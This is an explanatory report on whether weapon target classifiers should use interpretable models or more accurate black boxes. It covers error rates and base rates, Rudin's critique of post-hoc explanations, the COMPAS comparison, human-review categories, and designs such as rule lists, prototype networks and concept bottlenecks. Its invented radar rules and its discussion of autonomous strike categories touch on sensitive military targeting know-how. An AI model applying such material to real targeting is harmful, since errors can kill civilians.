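# Interpretable models versus more accurate black boxes in weapon systems

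## Target classifiers, their errors and what makes a model interpretable

A target classifier is software that assigns a class, such as tank, truck or bus, to an object that a military sensor has detected. Some classifiers sit inside a weapon, where the assigned class can trigger a strike. Others run on a surveillance aircraft or in a command post and pass candidate targets to a person. Engineers use the term automatic target recognition (ATR) for the wider task of detecting and classifying possible targets in sensor data. Older ATR software applies rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer software often relies on machine learning, in which engineers supply many labelled examples and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels. The finished model may classify objects well but contain millions of numbers whose combined effect nobody can follow. A military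 that adopts such software may therefore have to choose between a model that scores higher in tests and one that its own people can understand.

### From sensor data to an alert

A target classifier's input depends on the sensor. A radar track is a series of positions over time, from which software computes an object's speed and heading. Video is a grid of brightness or colour values that changes many times a second. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images of the ground in any weather, day or night, but they look little like photographs because grainy noise covers the scene and tall objects appear to lean towards the radar.

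*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical way of processing such images to a design that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. A fast first pass over a large scene discards the regions that obviously hold no target. A slower pass over the remaining regions separates likely targets from natural clutter. The final stage, the classifier, measures features of each remaining object, such as the relative positions of its strongest radar reflections, and assigns it a category or even a model, for example a Boeing 737 rather than an Airbus A330. An object that the first pass discards never reaches the classifier, so the classifier's test score can overstate how well the whole chain performs.

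A target classifier outputs a class and a score, such as "tank, 0.83". The score usually runs from 0 to 1 and looks like a probability, but 0.83 does not necessarily mean that 83 of every 100 such objects are tanks. Somebody has to set the threshold at which a score produces an alert on an operator's screen. This object would produce an alert if the threshold were 0.8, but not if it were 0.9.

In an autonomous weapon, the same step can trigger the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the general description that sensor readings must match a "target profile". According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a profile may consist of the shape, the infrared or radar signature, or the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. The user activates the weapon without choosing the specific object it will strike,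 or the exact time and place.

### Two kinds of error, and why accuracy hides them

A false positive is a civilian or protected object that the software classifies as a lawful target. A false negative is a lawful target that it misses. Raising the threshold for classifying something as a target reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that militaries acting in good faith will choose cautious settings and accept the extra misses. Wood bases this assumption on the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

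Accuracy is the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly. The base rate is the share of objects that really are lawful targets. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a sensor, of which 100 are lawful targets and 900 are civilian, so the base rate is 10 per cent. The table compares two imaginary classifiers on this traffic.

| Classifier | Lawful targets reported | Lawful targets missed (false negatives) | Civilian vehicles reported (false positives) | Civilian vehicles not reported | Accuracy |
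|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports a target | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| Reports 90% of lawful targets and 10% of civilian vehicles | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% |

If one vehicle in ten is a target, a classifier that never reports a target is 90 per cent accurate but has no military use. A second classifier with the same accuracy finds nine targets in ten, but half of the 180 vehicles it reports as targets are civilian. A commander cannot distinguish the two classifiers by accuracy alone.

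The base rate matters just as much. If the working classifier is moved to a road where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are lawful targets, it reports 9 of the 10, along with 99 of the 990 civilian vehicles. The same software is still 90 per cent accurate, but about 92 per cent of its reports are wrong. A test set in which half the images show tanks therefore gives little idea of how often a report will be false in a town with hardly any tanks.

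For this reason engineers also report recall, the share of lawful targets that the software detects, and precision, the share of its detections that are correct. The working classifier has a recall of 90 per cent on both roads, but its precision falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues call for a SAR system to have both a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. A published false-alarm rate still needs careful interpretation, because many false alarms in SAR work come from natural clutter. Mistaking a bus for a tank can kill everyone aboard, which is a worse error than wasting a missile on a boulder.

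The choice of test cases can distort any of these figures. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from fertility medicine, where developers had reported a standard summary of performance across all thresholds. The figure was too high because the sample included many obvious cases. Testing a target classifier mostly on empty fields and tanks in the open would inflate its score in the same way.

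### Interpretable models, black boxes and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is built so that people can follow the computation behind each output. For example, a hypothetical model might use the rule that it reports any vehicle more than six metres long, more than three metres wide and hottest at the rear. Anyone can apply this rule by hand, and anyone who knows farms can see that it will sometimes report a combine harvester. Being readable does not make the rule more accurate, but it lets people foresee this mistake before the weapon is deployed.

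Rudin and colleagues put the general idea as an optimisation problem. The designer looks for the model *f*, within some class of models, that solves:

minimise (1/n) Σ Loss(*f*, zᵢ) + C × Penalty(*f*), subject to Constraint(*f*)

The number of training examples is n, and zᵢ is one of them. The loss measures how badly the model does on that example. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to follow, for instance with each extra rule, and the constraint excludes some forms of model. The constant C sets how much additional training error the designer will accept for a simpler model. With C at zero and no constraint, the formula describes ordinary machine learning. A larger C raises the error on the training examples or leaves it unchanged, though the simpler model may do as well or better on new data.

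A black box is a model whose computation is secret or too complex for people to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term in both senses. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple arithmetic units, are usually too complex to follow. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is proprietary. A defence ministry can use a purchase contract to make a supplier disclose a secret formula, but disclosure does not make a deep network easier to follow.

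A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a black box's output afterwards, and it may not match what the model computed. For images, it is often a heat map marking the pixels that most influenced the output. Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. "Explainable AI", a common term in military writing, can refer to either approach, and Rudin and colleagues complain that much of the research literature confuses the two.

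Interpretability is also a matter of degree. Rudin's spectrum runs from models in which a reader can see how all the variables act together to models with a single light restriction, for example that the output must rise whenever a certain input rises. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021), a legal study of opaque software in weapons, cites a distinction between strong black boxes, which are completely opaque, and weak ones, which allow a loose ranking of the variables by importance. It adds that a weapon may combine several individually readable models into a system whose overall operation nobody can follow. A review of the classifier alone could miss this.

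The standard for interpretability depends on the data. For a table of measurements such as speed, length and temperature, a short list of rules is usually best, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Rudin and colleagues point out that using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier understandable. For images they recommend neural networks that compare each image with known cases, or that represent recognisable concepts separately, so that a person can inspect the intermediate steps.

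Interpretability also depends on who is using the model. Kwik and Van Engers note that deep networks are especially hard to explain to non-specialists, among whom they count military decision-makers. An engineer with a week to study a model may understand it when an operator with ten seconds cannot. A supplier's claim that a classifier is interpretable means little until the supplier says who can interpret it and how long they need.

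### Three settings of human review

How much a false positive matters depends partly on who sees it before the weapon fires. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems, sorts weapons by the operator's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches those categories to common terms such as "human in the loop".

An "out of the loop" weapon selects and engages targets once someone has activated it, with no human review during the attack. A false positive therefore leads to a strike unless another safeguard stops it. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably works this way, according to the Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

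When a human is "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator monitors it and can stop an engagement. A false positive leads to a strike if the operator doesn't notice it in time. Many guns that shoot down incoming missiles work this way.

When a human must approve ("in the loop"), the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The classifier may still find, identify and rank candidates, so a false positive leads to a strike if the operator accepts it. The US category also lets the operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the choice of individual targets to the weapon. In a Just Security scenario, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear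 whether the original approval still covers a search for single tanks nearby.

The operator's role is often a choice about how the machine is used rather than a fixed property of it. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement. The categories may also change, because *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

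These settings determine who could use an interpretable model, and when. Wood observes that an explanation has no value during a mission that nobody is watching, though designers can still learn from it before the mission and troubleshooters can learn from it afterwards. Where a person can veto or must approve the system's actions, that person could also read the explanation, if the pace of the fighting leaves time to read it.

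### Weapons for which the choice does not arise

Many autonomous weapons now in service contain no learned classifier, so they involve no choice between an interpretable model and a more accurate black box. Wood lists missiles that home in on the radio emissions of radar stations and jammers, anti-tank munitions that respond to ground vibration, sound or radar returns, and missile defences that rely mainly on an aircraft's speed and heading. These criteria are simple and fixed, and users need to predict when the weapon will work more than they need to know why. The ICRC adds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent.

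However, simple criteria do not make a weapon safe. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. A pressure mine's rule is easy to understand, but the mine will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier.

Militaries face this choice when they want to strike more kinds of target in more kinds of place. Kwik and Van Engers explain that learned models then look attractive because programmers cannot anticipate every scene in a city or foresee how an enemy will adapt, and often cannot write down how they themselves recognise a threat. The ICRC sees militaries moving in this direction, rapidly bringing AI into targeting and developing offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

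Whatever the software, the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) places three duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks:

- Distinction: they may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives, and never against civilians, except those who are taking a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
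- Precaution: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful.

None of these duties specifies a required accuracy or mentions interpretability. Experts disagree about whether a military has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Kwik and Van Engers assume that opaque models sacrifice transparency for performance, while Rudin and colleagues maintain that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off. The dispute is about the accuracy gap, the difference in test accuracy between the best black box and the best interpretable model for the same task. If the gap is zero, a military gives up no accuracy by choosing the interpretable model. Otherwise, it has to decide how much accuracy, if any, to give up for interpretability.

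## The case against explaining black boxes, and whether it holds for weapons

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the briefing that introduced the programme to bidders, included a chart that plotted the machine-learning methods of the time by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was accurate but hard to explain, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easier to explain but less accurate. The chart implied that anyone who wants to understand a model has to accept lower accuracy.

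### A chart without data

The formal call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), made the same point in words, describing "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. DARPA based this partly on the history of early AI systems, which reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read and could print out their steps, but cost too much to build and coped badly with the real world. The agency offered to fund three approaches to explainability rather than conclude that soldiers must put up with black boxes. These were deep networks with more explainable internal features, interpretable models, and methods that probe a black box from outside and fit a simpler model to its behaviour.

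Rudin objects that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. No one had run several algorithms on the same dataset to produce it, although it looks like the result of such an experiment. It is also not obvious what a fair experiment would be. Comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would show little about interpretable models in general.

Rudin is right about the data, but DARPA did not claim otherwise. The label on Gunning's slide reads "Explainability (notional)". In a later account of the work, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha call the chart a "notional graph" and write only that there "seems to be" a tension. The chart showed what experienced researchers believed, which is weak evidence, though the belief could still be true.

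Rudin also objects that the chart assumes a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts fit a model, use its results to find faults in the data, and fit it again. They find those faults more easily when they can read the model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained far more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, and its most accurate models were simple ones. Developers of a target classifier could gain in the same way if they had time to revise their training data.

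DARPA's programme later produced evidence against a strict trade-off. Turek's 2021 briefing, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describes a technique that checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence as it did in training. The technique raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on a set of bird pictures and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. The classifier was still a deep network, so the result shows that methods developed for explanation can improve a black box, but not that an interpretable model would have matched its accuracy.

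### Four problems with explaining a black box

Rudin gives four reasons why adding a post-hoc explanation to a military's black box does not work for the people who need to understand it, even if the black box is more accurate.

A post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere. If it did, users could replace the black box with the explanation. In Rudin's example, an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, but a user cannot tell whether a particular case belongs to the other 10 per cent. Even an explanation that reproduces every output may rely on different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that depended on race to account for the scores of COMPAS, the program that US courts use to predict rearrest. Rudin argues that COMPAS itself might not use race, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. An explanation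 of a target classifier could likewise point to a vehicle's gun barrel when the classifier had responded to its tracks.

The logic is sound, but Rudin then concludes that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either, which goes too far. People can have good reasons to rely on a machine that nobody has explained to them, such as a long record of realistic tests. An unreliable explanation only deprives them of a way to check the output in front of them.

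An explanation can also leave out how the model used the evidence. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heat maps, one marking the evidence for a husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look almost the same. They show which pixels mattered but not what the network did with them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, so readers never learn that the map for an absurd class is just as convincing. A heat map can usefully show an operator that the classifier responded to a vehicle and not to the trees behind it, but the map might look the same whether the label was "tank" or "fire engine".

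A black box's output is also hard to combine with facts outside its data. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out. Targeting staff could face the same difficulty. A classifier might give a truck a score of 0.83 for "military transport" just after the operator hears that an aid agency is moving similar trucks along the same road. The operator cannot work out how far to lower the score without knowing what went into it.

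Finally, a black box with an explanation is two models, and either can be wrong. When an output looks strange, engineers have to find out whether the fault lies in the classifier or in the explanation. Rudin adds that complicated models make input errors more likely. COMPAS involves more than 130 items, so if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, over half of all forms will contain an error. But according to the *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, most of the 137 items play no part in the risk score. Typing errors matter little for a weapon that takes its data from sensors, but engineers would still have to troubleshoot two models.

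### COMPAS against three rules

Rudin's main example of an unnecessary black box is COMPAS, which she and her colleagues compared with a short list of rules in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone et al., 2017). The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. After excluding incomplete records, the team had data on 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014.

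The team's algorithm, CORELS, adds a penalty for each rule to the share of training cases that a list misclassifies, and looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest total. The team set the penalty at 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to earn its place. Trying every possible list would take far too long. CORELS instead builds lists rule by rule and calculates the lowest total that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If a finished list has already beaten that total, CORELS discards the unfinished list along with everything that could grow from it. Once it has examined or discarded every candidate, the remaining list is provably the best of its kind on the training data. One such list reads:

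1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.

For everyone else, it predicts no new charge.

To test the method, Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts. They learned ten lists, each from nine of the parts, and tested each list on the part left out. The lists differed slightly in their age bands, and some had a fourth rule. On average they classified 66.5 per cent of the test cases correctly, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS when a medium or high score was counted as a prediction of a new charge. Results varied by nearly two points between test parts, so the lists and COMPAS were about equally accurate.

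Both methods also wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. For the rule list, a likely reason is visible in the rules, which depend on age and past offences. Black defendants in the records tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants. Readability did not make the rules fair, but it let critics dispute specific rules.

The comparison makes a strong case against paying for COMPAS, but it is much weaker evidence about deep networks. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin accepts that it would be interpretable if the company published its formula. Angelino and colleagues' rule lists also matched more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. But the methods may have tied because the records contain little information about future crime. COMPAS and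 the rule lists were each wrong about a third of the time, and when no method predicts well, a simple model has little accuracy to lose. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, criticises the habit of using such data to show good performance without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

A second test in the same paper looks a little more like target detection, because it involved finding something rare. Of 325,800 people whom New York police had frisked or searched on suspicion of carrying a weapon, only about 3.3 per cent had one. Lists of three to five rules would have found at least 40 per cent of the weapons while selecting fewer than a quarter of the people. But the paper compared these lists with another simple formula, so the test does not measure the accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes.

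Weapons engineers could not use the method unchanged. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models do not account for the consequences of true and false positives, and CORELS counts every mistake equally. In targeting, a false positive can kill civilians, so a designer would have to penalize it more heavily. The best rule list and its accuracy might then both be quite different.

### Two policy proposals

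Rudin bases two policy proposals on this argument. The first would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway could count as false advertising. The second, weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy is worth having, and sellers would at least have to try interpretable methods.

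Neither proposal requires anyone to accept lower accuracy. The ban applies only where an interpretable model is equally accurate, and the reporting duty leaves the decision to the buyer. Rudin has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, but accepts that one could exist. If a defence ministry finds that the black box is two points more accurate, Rudin's proposals do not settle which model it should buy. The four objections to post-hoc explanations give the ministry a reason to want the interpretable model, but they do not establish how much accuracy it should give up to get one.

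A ministry could still write the reporting duty into its contracts if it defined "the same level of performance". Two models with equal accuracy can make very different errors, so the ministry would need to compare false positives and false negatives separately, at the thresholds it intends to use.

Someone would also need to make a serious attempt at the interpretable model. Rudin admits that such models can take more computing and expert time, and that many organisations have no staff who can build them. A supplier with a black box to sell has little reason to try. Rudin suggests paying developers of interpretable models a lump sum, because they could not rely on licence fees once the model was public. A ministry could pay a second team a lump sum to build one without publishing it.

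### From courtrooms to weapons

Rudin's examples come mostly from courts, hospitals, lending and power supply. Data in those fields are often tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of offences. Rudin's claim that simple and complex methods perform alike is mainly about tables, and an appendix concedes that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech. Some targeting data, such as speeds and headings from radar tracks, resemble a table, but video and SAR images do not.

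For images, Rudin relies on prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with stored parts of training images. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that accurate interpretable models should exist in many fields, but this does not guarantee that one exists for a particular sensor.

Some users of weapon systems also have much less time to study an explanation. Clancey (2019), drawing on experience of designing systems at NASA, asks whether the user must decide within seconds or minutes, or has days or weeks to work with the program. A judge can adjourn a hearing to study a risk score, but an air-defence operator facing a missile cannot put off the decision. The engineers and lawyers who examine the weapon before its adoption can take much longer.

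Enemies can game a weapon's model more easily than defendants can game a formula that uses their age, because soldiers can change how a truck looks. Rudin answers worries about gaming by arguing that a system people can game was probably badly designed, but she had product ratings and credit scores in mind. However, a military can hide an interpretable model's rules from its enemies and still let its own engineers, lawyers and operators read them.

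Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations still applies to weapons, because an explanation of a radar classifier can be as unfaithful or incomplete as an explanation of a risk score. But the fact that interpretable models match the accuracy of black boxes on criminal records is no evidence that they will do so on radar images, so a military has to measure the accuracy gap separately for each sensor and task.

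### Who can use an explanation in combat

Rudin questions whether explanations of black boxes are true. Wood argues that even true explanations mostly help designers and troubleshooters, rather than people carrying out a military operation.

Nobody can read an explanation during an unsupervised mission, so officers would have to study the system's explanations before launch. Wood argues that they cannot know in advance the angle from which the weapon will approach an object, the temperature or the light, and any of these may alter the output. A complete set of explanations would be too long to use, and a shortened set might omit the conditions the weapon meets.

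Supervised weapons raise a different problem, because a brief explanation may leave out the factor that caused an error, while a full one takes too long to read and may require training in computer science. Wood borrows the husky example to show how badly an explanation can mislead. Operators who have watched a system perform well may treat whatever it displays as a justification for the strike.

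Wood also worries that explainability could give commanders false confidence. They may assume that someone trained on one explainable system can operate another, or that any careful person can operate one with little preparation. Explainability may become a "check box" that makes a weapon seem acceptable even when nobody can reliably predict its behaviour.

Wood would put the effort into training people and machines together, and compares the operator to the handler of a combat dog. The handler does not know the dog's reasons but knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general but predict this one less well. Wood cites the USS Vincennes as a warning. In 1988 the American cruiser's crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. In Wood's account, the causes were failures of teamwork between the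 crew and its combat system and between units, which more explainable software would not have addressed.

DARPA's user studies, which had about 12,700 participants, partly support this view. Turek reports that the mental effort of interpreting explanations could hinder people's performance. But explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases, which is when an operator most needs help. About 10,800 of the participants took part unsupervised, many presumably online, so the findings are a poor guide to behaviour under fire.

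The comparison with dogs also has a weakness. A handler can learn from many missions with the same dog, whereas a loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack. Operators could learn from other munitions with the same classifier, but those share its faults, so an unnoticed error could occur in many places at once. A software update may also change the classifier's behaviour and make some of the operators' experience outdated.

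### Reading the whole model before use

Wood's objections apply mainly to explanations that a system gives case by case. But people can inspect an interpretable model itself before anyone uses it. The three rules from Broward County determine the prediction for every possible defendant, so nobody needs a separate explanation for each one. Reviewers of a weapon could inspect a rule about length, width and heat in the same way. Once they thought of the combine harvester, they could change the rule or forbid the weapon's use over farmland.

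A short rule list comes close to what Wood asks for. Wood argues that nobody can know exactly what a weapon will do, because nobody knows what it will encounter, and that the proper question is what it will do given various inputs. Reviewers can use a short rule list to answer that question for every input. They can do this before launch, so the list is useful even for an unsupervised weapon. An operator who has learned three rules in training also doesn't need to read an explanation during an attack.

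The reply weakens as the sensor data become more complex. A court clerk can look up a defendant's age, whereas software has to estimate a vehicle's length from an image. If a deep network makes that estimate, reviewers who fully understand the rule may still not know when the length will be wrong. Prototype networks pose a harder problem. Reviewers can inspect the stored image parts in advance, but they cannot foresee how closely a new object seen from an odd angle or in poor light will match them. Wood's objection about unknown conditions still largely applies to these models.

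A readable model can still give people false confidence. They may test a rule too little because it looks sensible on paper. Only experiments can show whether people catch more errors when they can read the model.

Still, Wood and Rudin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wood accepts that designers and troubleshooters benefit from knowing why a system behaves as it does, and Turek adds regulators, who need to check that its decisions meet legal and policy requirements. People in all three roles can work before or after an attack, when they have time to study the system. If a ministry gives up accuracy for an interpretable classifier, it should expect most of the benefit to go to them, and much less to an operator with ten seconds to decide.

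## How interpretable target classifiers work

Engineers, lawyers and troubleshooters may have time to study a classifier, but its design limits what they can learn from it. Rule lists and scoring systems start from a few measurements, and a person can repeat the whole calculation by hand. Prototype networks, concept bottleneck models and a recent radar method first process an image with a deep network, so people can follow only the later steps of the computation.

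### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list takes a set of measurements and applies the first if-then rule that fits, as in the three rules for Broward County. CORELS, the algorithm that found those rules, looks for the list *f* with the lowest value of:

(share of training cases that *f* misclassifies) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

Rudin describes λ (lambda), the penalty for each rule, as the training accuracy that the designer would give up to have one rule fewer.

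Suppose an air-defence unit wants to pick out cruise missiles among its radar tracks. It has 1,000 labelled tracks for training, of which 100 are missiles. An invented rule list might read:

1. If the speed is above 250 metres per second and the altitude is below 500 metres, report a missile.
2. Otherwise, if the speed is above 150 metres per second, the altitude is below 200 metres and the heading is within 15 degrees of the direction to the base, report a missile.

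For every other track, the software reports nothing. The table uses invented error counts to show how λ determines the length of the list.

| Rules in the list | Training tracks misclassified | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

When λ is 0.01, the two-rule list has the lowest total, although it misclassifies six more training tracks than the three-rule list. If λ were 0.005, the algorithm would keep the third rule.

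A reviewer can check any track against the list. A track at 180 metres per second, 150 metres up and heading straight for the base is too slow for rule 1 but matches rule 2, so the software reports a missile. A friendly jet returning low and fast would also match rule 2. A missile flying at the same speed but taking an indirect route would match neither rule. The reviewer can foresee both mistakes without a test flight, but needs data to estimate how often they will happen.

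Older methods add conditions one at a time and then prune some, and Rudin warns that they may produce 200 conditions where five would do. If such a list performs badly, engineers can't tell whether the search was poor or no short list could have done better. With CORELS, they can tell from the proof that comes with the list. The algorithm took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

A scoring system adds up points instead of applying rules in order. Rudin traces the idea to a criminological model of 1928, and physicians now have hundreds of such systems, many of which they built by hand. The algorithm RiskSLIM learns the points from data. It allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty of λ for every measurement that receives any points. Rounding the output of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers is easier, but tends to give less accurate results. An invented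 scoring system for the same radar tracks could be:

- Start at −4.
- Add 3 if the speed is above 200 metres per second.
- Add 2 if the altitude is below 300 metres.
- Add 2 if the heading is within 15 degrees of the direction to the base.

The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the total *s* into a probability. A track that meets all three conditions has a total of 3, which gives a probability of 95 per cent. If the operator then learns that the altitude reading is faulty, they can subtract its two points, which lowers the probability to 73 per cent. An operator could not adjust a black box's score in this way. The percentages are only reliable if missiles are about as common in the field as in the training data.

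Both designs depend on their measurements. Radar supplies speed, altitude and heading fairly directly, but a camera supplies only pixels.

### Prototype networks

People often justify a judgement about a picture by pointing to a part of it and saying what it resembles, and prototype networks work similarly. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented a well-known version, ProtoPNet, built partly with money from Lincoln Laboratory, the defence research centre behind the classical radar design. They trained it separately on photographs of 200 bird species and of 196 car models.

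ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A deep network converts the picture into a grid of seven by seven cells. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe one region of the picture.
2. The software compares every cell with the stored prototypes, ten for each class. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length, taken from one region of one training image.
3. It converts the distance *d* between a cell and a prototype into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. A smaller distance gives a higher score. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching cell.
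4. It multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total is the output.

In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a stored woodpecker head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with a score of 4.392. These and the other weighted scores made woodpecker the winning class. A tank classifier of this design could show an operator the gun barrel in the new image beside a stored barrel, along with the score and weight. This comparison is part of the computation that produced the answer, unlike the heat maps that researchers add to black boxes.

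Developers only have to label each training image with its class. The training algorithm adjusts the deep network so that images contain regions close to a prototype of their own class and far from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest region from a real training image of that class, so people can look at it. Finally, it reduces the negative weights so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a truck because it has no turret". On cropped bird pictures, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same deep network without prototypes.

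If reviewers find a prototype that shows only a patch of grass, they can delete it. Chen and colleagues found that such background prototypes often have close matches in several classes, so software can remove many of them automatically. A later design, PIP-Net, can abstain if it finds no confident match. That would be valuable in a weapon that may encounter a vehicle that wasn't in its training data.

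But people may misunderstand what a match means. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on these networks and concluded that a match does not reveal whether shape, colour or texture produced it. The stored patches are rectangles, which may contain several things. An operator who sees a gun barrel in both the stored patch and the new image will probably assume that the barrels matched, although the network may have responded to the camouflage paint behind them. In one case from the survey, a network gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of bird parts that may look quite different to a person.

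Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by applying ordinary image compression to the training pictures of only 100 of the 200 bird species. The compression was barely visible, but it gave the network a cue to the species. When the researchers replaced compressed test pictures of those species with the uncompressed originals, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the two versions looked the same to a person. The display had shown matching heads and wings, with no sign that compression mattered. The researchers also found that deliberately added, invisible noise could make the network match a bird's head to its stomach.

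The problem shown in the compression experiment is a realistic risk for militaries. Hoffmann and colleagues note that differences in compression can arise when training data come from several sources. A military might have drone footage of enemy tanks but take its pictures of civilian trucks from the internet. A prototype network could then separate the two partly by image quality, and reviewers who checked every stored part would see only tracks, wheels and barrels.

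A classifier can also have too many prototypes to check properly. With ten prototypes for each of 20 vehicle types, it has 200. Elhadri and colleagues report that fixing the number per class produces many duplicates, and that nobody knows how to find the best number. Using fewer prototypes makes the classifier easier to read but tends to make its predictions worse.

### Concept bottleneck models

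Ordinary prototypes are not trained to represent named things, so they may capture recurring visual patterns rather than concepts that people use (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026, *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*). In a concept bottleneck model, developers choose a list of named attributes, and a deep network gives each one a score between 0 and 1. A separate and usually simpler step then computes the class from those scores alone.

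Military vehicles seem to suit this design. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) pairs short descriptions with the vehicles in MSTAR, a public set of SAR images that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released. The descriptions include "tracked" for the T-72 tank and the D7 bulldozer, and "wheeled" for the BTR-70 troop carrier. Since the tank and the bulldozer both have tracks, the attribute list also needs something like a turret and a blade to tell them apart.

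A hypothetical model computes the score for a tank as tracks + 3 × turret, and the score for a bulldozer as tracks + 3 × blade. If the deep network gives 0.9 for tracks, 0.7 for turret and 0.4 for blade, the tank scores 3.0 and the bulldozer 2.1, so the model classifies the vehicle as a tank. An operator who can see from another camera that the vehicle has no turret can change the turret value to 0. The tank's score then falls to 0.9, and the model classifies the vehicle as a bulldozer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested such corrections on bird pictures and on grading osteoarthritis, and found that they could substantially improve accuracy.

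Somebody has to label the attributes in the training images, which is expensive. Some newer versions use a language model to propose the attributes and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to label them. But *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that these labels are only as reliable as CLIP and may not match what is in a particular image.

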